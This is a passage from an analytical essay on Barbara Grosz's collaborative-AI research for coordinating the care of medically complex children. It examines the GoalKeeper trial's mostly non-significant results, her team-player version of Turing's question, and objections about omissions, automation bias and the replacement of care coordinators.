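The trial found no statistically significant effect on its primary outcome. Goal-setting scores fell by 0.43 points in the control group and rose by 0.03 with GoalKeeper. The averages in the table suggest a slight fall with GoalKeeper, probably because some parents answered only the first survey. The effects on problem-solving and coordination were not significant either, and shared decision-making and communication were almost the same in both groups.

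The only significant result favoring GoalKeeper was in overall quality of care, which fell by 0.48 points in the control group and rose by 0.01 with GoalKeeper. This score combines the questionnaire's other three domains, so it does not add independent evidence. The researchers did not list it as an outcome when they registered the trial, and they describe no correction for testing several outcomes.

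The paper gives no confidence intervals, but rough ones can be estimated from its test statistics. GoalKeeper's advantage is 0.46 points for goal-setting (95 percent interval about −0.03 to 0.95) and 0.49 points for overall quality (about 0.01 to 0.97). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of half a point. The data are compatible with a benefit about twice that size and with almost none.

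### Why even the positive result is doubtful

Parents filled in the first survey after the visit, so it was not a true baseline. By then, the GoalKeeper families had already used the goal-setting module, the main thing the trial was testing. Those parents gave lower scores, although they should have given higher ones if the conversation improved care right away.

A month later, the GoalKeeper group was ahead on goal-setting by 0.21 points. With 27 parents answering in each group and scores that varied so widely, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The case for GoalKeeper therefore depends on the control group's decline from a higher starting point. The researchers suggest that goal-setting protects against a gradual decline in care between visits. This could be right, but if the GoalKeeper group started low by chance, its scores would probably improve relative to the control group's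 even if the software did nothing.

Parents in the GoalKeeper group reported more distress, which the researchers say may have lowered their initial ratings. The researchers also suggest that the unfamiliar software may have made the visit seem worse, or that the difference may have been due to chance.

The pandemic may also have contributed. Recruitment stopped from March 13 to July 20, 2020, because the hospital barred in-person research and the team did not want to enroll families remotely for a tool meant to be used together in person. GoalKeeper families tended to enroll later, so they were more likely to answer during the pandemic. The pandemic did not emerge as a theme in their exit interviews, but its effect is unknown because the analysis did not adjust for when families enrolled.

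The trial also lost more GoalKeeper families than control families, eight compared with two, by the one-month survey. If the eight included parents who disliked GoalKeeper or whose children were sicker, the remaining GoalKeeper families' scores would look too good. The researchers acknowledge this but note that the families who left did not differ significantly on recorded characteristics. They also acknowledge that the trial took place in one health system, enrolled mostly well-educated parents, and was too short to observe a second visit with GoalKeeper.

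The published results omit two analyses planned in Stanford University's registration. The first would have counted the parents whose view of goal-centered care had changed after three months, and the second would have examined whether parents' health literacy altered the effect. The second would have been especially useful because many parents in the 2020 interviews had low health literacy.

The paper attributes the better-maintained quality of care to the goal-setting module, since hardly anyone used the tracking one. That is a reasonable guess if GoalKeeper had an effect at all, but the trial did not test the modules separately, and the researchers say the mechanism is unclear.

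*Novel Web-Based Technology to Promote Goal-Setting in Complex Chronic Illness* recommends building the goal prompts into the visit note, the after-visit summary and the patient portal, and training providers to use them. The journal received the manuscript in December 2024, almost four years after the last follow-up, and accepted it in January 2026. There is no public sign that Stanford or any other hospital has used GoalKeeper since the trial, or that anyone has tested, with patients, a version that shares information automatically.

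## What does Grosz conclude about AI that supports people?

Grosz thinks AI researchers should build systems that work with people rather than replace them. She held this view long before GoalKeeper. Her curriculum vitae (Grosz, 2024) lists a 1994 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence called "Collaborative Systems", and several lectures between 1998 and 2001 on making computers "team players". In an undated Harvard Gazette interview, probably from about the same time, she said that for almost any task people would rather have a computer as a partner than as "an (unthinking) servant". Her example was a program that fails to find a file, makes the user click "OK", and then needs the user to enter the drive, folder and sub-folder.

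Grosz later used the children's care as one of her examples, but she mentions it in her public statements less often than one might expect. Most of those statements make her argument in general terms.

### The general argument

Grosz states her conclusion about AI that supports people most clearly in *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*, an interview for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The interview is undated, but it introduces her as part of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose standing committee she sat on from 2015 to 2019. She mentions software that predicts which patients are likely to return to the emergency room, but doesn't mention the children's care.

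Grosz gives three reasons to build AI that complements people instead of copying human intelligence. The first, which she gives jokingly, is that a man and a woman already have a good way to make a new human intelligence. The second is that human intelligence is limited, so it is an odd thing to copy. The third is that any system will have to operate among people. A fully autonomous car still meets pedestrians and cyclists, and a semi-autonomous one has to hand control back to its driver in a way that suits how people pay attention. She concludes that designers should plan for people from the start and bring in psychologists, social scientists and ethicists before releasing anything.

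The first two reasons are objections to copying the human mind, which automating a job rarely requires. The third shows that the designers of a driverless car need to understand pedestrians, but the car still replaces the taxi driver. So the general argument doesn't establish when supporting people is better than replacing them. That depends on the particular job, which is why the example of children's care is useful to Grosz's case.

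### A new version of Turing's question

A computer passes Alan Turing's 1950 test if it can converse on any subject so well that a questioner cannot tell it from a person. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, Grosz (2012) argued that the test suited a time when one person used one computer, usually for a mathematical problem. People and computers now work in networks, often on shared tasks. She therefore proposed that Turing would now ask whether a computer could belong to a team for a long time, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its human teammates noticing that it isn't human.

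Grosz explains that the computer would have to act sensibly enough that its teammates do not wonder whether it is thinking at all, though it would not have to pretend to be a person. To act this sensibly, it would need a model of what its teammates know, prefer and can do, and it would have to work out what to tell whom and when. Researchers could start with simple group activities and measure partial success, which Turing's original test does not allow.

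This could describe a care team, but the article doesn't mention health care. Grosz made the connection in the abstract of her 2013 keynote, where she wrote that her group was developing agents to support health care providers and patients. She also called for a division of labor that respects the "complementary strengths of people and computer agents". The abstract does not mention children. The titles of two of her 2014 talks mentioned health care coordination, and one of them also mentioned the "Turing Challenge". Her lecture titles in 2016 and 2017 returned to the general question of whether a system is smart enough to work with us.

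The new question fits a little awkwardly with the argument against replacing people. If a computer behaved so much like a good colleague that nobody noticed the difference, it could presumably take a colleague's place. The 2012 article even describes the aim of her group's research as systems that act as "full partners".

In their 2013 workshop paper, Amir and colleagues were more modest. They contrasted their plans with an earlier experiment in which a person and a computer played a game as equals. In health care, the agents would only assist, because they were "unlikely to replace caregivers" in complex treatment decisions. That reason is a forecast about what computers can do, not a principle about what people should allow them to do, so it would give less reason to limit agents to assisting if computers improved.

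### Where she uses the children's care

Grosz gives the fullest account of this work in her own voice in *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, a 2018 paper based on her 2017 lecture for a lifetime achievement award. She describes the children's many providers, the interviews and the FLECS features. She introduces this material as a digression, to show how a theory of teamwork can guide design when a system knows little about people's plans. She does not use it there to argue against replacing anyone.

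In the paper, Grosz derives from SharedPlans the rule that an agent cannot commit to something it knows it cannot do, and she says that few dialogue systems obey it. People who hear a phone assistant name the nearest emergency room will expect it to know where they can get a sprained ankle treated. But when her students asked one assistant the ankle question, it responded with web pages on how to treat a sprain. She warns that the same failure could be disastrous if the question were about a heart attack.

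In 2019 Grosz returned to the general argument in a commentary on an essay by the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan, who had called for a new engineering discipline for systems that learn from data. According to the abstract of *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, his account lacked a historical lesson and "a crucial dimension of the engineering challenges". The *Harvard Data Science Review* published her commentary as *The AI Revolution Needs Expertise in People, Publics, and Societies*, which suggests what she thought was missing. The abstract does not mention health care.

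Grosz returned to care coordination in *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay with her former postdoctoral fellow Kobi Gal (Gal and Grosz, 2022). They list it among their opening examples of computers acting in groups that include people. Citing the Stanford interviews, they advise researchers to talk to a system's intended users, or watch them, to learn what it should do. They say the design cycle for a hospital agent needs to include physicians, nurses and patients.

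Gal and Grosz also cite the experiment with student writers as evidence that MIP-DOI raised productivity and lowered perceived workload compared with standard approaches. They do not mention that a random selection of changes did just as well.

### The argument from the children's care

None of these statements contains the whole argument from the children's care. Pieced together from several of them and from the project's papers, it runs roughly as follows:

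1. Good care for these children depends on what a dozen or more people know, and on what the family wants.
2. The care goes wrong because those people do not coordinate. Each may be doing his or her own job well.
3. Computers can search large amounts of information, and clinicians have little time, so computers should take on the work of choosing what to share and with whom.
4. Computers are unlikely to replace caregivers in complex treatment decisions, so people should keep making them.
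5. What is worth sharing depends on how the team works, so designers have to study the team before they build anything.

The second step is the most doubtful. Emmy's invented story implies it, but the interviews could not show whether anyone prescribes badly. If poor clinical decisions are also common, a computer that advised on treatment might help these children more than one that passed messages.

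The workshop paper also leaves open whether an agent should share information on its own or only recommend what to share. Amir and colleagues planned to test both kinds of agent in games. In the simpler game, two players try to meet, using the terrain they see to work out whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming. Each message carries a penalty. People would decide where to move, and the agents would handle the messages.

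Amir and colleagues based a second game on discussions with a pediatrician, and it resembled a care team more closely than the first. Three players have to agree on goals that do not conflict. They learn how much a goal is worth only as they approach it, much as a doctor learns whether a treatment works for a child only after starting it. They cannot see each other's moves, and each also has private goals, which represent a doctor's other patients. The researchers planned to measure the players' scores and the time players saved by not having to communicate.

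The later experiment with student writers compared different ways of selecting changes, so it doesn't show which kind of agent works better. Giving a person the last word over an agent's recommendations may add little safety if that person can't judge them. Suppose the agent suggests that the gastroenterologist tell the respiratory therapist about a change in feeding. The gastroenterologist needs the software because she doesn't know what the therapist is working on, so she has little basis for rejecting the suggestion or for noticing one that the agent failed to make.

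### Objections

It is hard to separate sharing information from making decisions. Emmy's neurologist may choose another drug if the software shows him the plan for day care, but he probably won't if it leaves the plan out. The software influences the treatment either way, which is the point of the project. A designer who sets the limit at five items, or gives general importance 10 percent of the weight, is making a small medical decision for every child on the system.

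The best reply is that parents and busy doctors already filter what each specialist learns, so the software only has to do better than they do. The 2014 design for GoalKeeper also at least let everyone see the whole plan. This is a good defense of highlighting some changes in a plan that people can still read in full, but a weaker one of any system that shows users only what it has selected.

Another objection is that support can create work. In the GoalKeeper trial, providers had to type in the goals, and parents were given a form that most never filled in. More generally, Gal and Grosz count "an unneeded alert or a request for irrelevant information" as a burden on people, and they note that success in the laboratory has not yet led to large-scale use.

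GoalKeeper was arguably a poor test of whether agents can save time on coordination, since the original plan was for them to gather information from the medical record by themselves. The promised saving is therefore still only a plan. The trial's main results were parents' ratings of their care, which do not measure how much time a team spent on coordination.

The hardest objection to the word "support" is that a system that supports the neurologist would also do much of the care coordinator's job. Some clinics, including Stanford's, employ a coordinator to keep track of who is doing what for a child. The 2013 agents would have identified what to share, found the right recipients and checked that people had done what they were supposed to do. At appointments, according to the Emmy paper by Amir and colleagues, an agent would play a role like that of "a trusted friend or patient advocate".

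Much of this work is currently done by unpaid parents or by nobody, so software that took it over would often not replace a paid worker. But a hospital that already pays a coordinator could buy the same software to save a salary, whatever its designers intended. Gal and Grosz discuss a similar problem with algorithms that researchers developed to encourage volunteers to keep working on science projects. A ride-sharing company might use one to keep tired drivers on the road. Gal and Grosz hold researchers, designers and developers responsible for preventing such misuse, though it is hard to see how a research group could control a hospital's staffing.

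### What language models change

Language models can now summarize long medical records. They can also put them into plain words for parents, a job the Emmy paper proposed giving to a crowd of volunteers. Unlike MIP-DOI, they can use the content of the notes. A language model with access to both Emmy's care plan and her neurologist's note could connect the drug's intestinal side effects with her toilet training, even if nobody had ever changed the two together.

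It could do this only if someone had written down the plan for day care. Emmy's parents had not told the neurologist about the plan, so even a perfect summary of his records would leave it out. Language models also don't give a clinic access to another organization's records. So the conversation about goals, the part of GoalKeeper that families and providers actually used, is still necessary.

Better models weaken the case for a fixed division of labor. In 2012 Grosz gave photographs and handwriting as examples of things computers interpret much less well than people, "at least to date". Ten years later, Gal and Grosz wrote that people were far better than computers at reasoning about causes and what would have happened otherwise. Computers now read photographs and handwriting well, and the claim about reasoning is much harder to defend for current models. An argument that leaves treatment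 to people because computers can't do it has to be revised each time computers improve.

The family's goals are a more durable reason to keep people involved, although Grosz does not make this argument in these statements. Medical skill cannot settle how much drowsiness a family should accept in exchange for fewer seizures, which is a reason to keep parents in the decision however good the computer becomes. It is a weaker reason to keep the neurologist, because a computer could also ask the parents about their goals.

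Grosz has commented on generative AI, though not on its use in health care. In her contribution to *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, a collection by members of the US national academies published after ChatGPT's release, she calls its successes with language "stunning" but warns of "pro-automation bias", the assumption that an answer is right because a computer produced it. She says computer scientists are as prone to this bias as anyone else. Years earlier, a physicist had complained to her that students who "just coded" no longer questioned their results. She regards checking what these models produce as a critical new challenge for AI researchers.

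Omissions are the hardest errors for a care team to check. If MIP-DOI ranks a change too low, a colleague may still come across it in the plan. But a doctor who reads a summary instead of the record has no sign that anything is missing, and checking the record would use up the time the summary saved. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source helps to catch false statements but not omissions. Emmy's parents would be the most likely to notice that day care was missing, so they would need to see the summary too, and checking it would add to their work.
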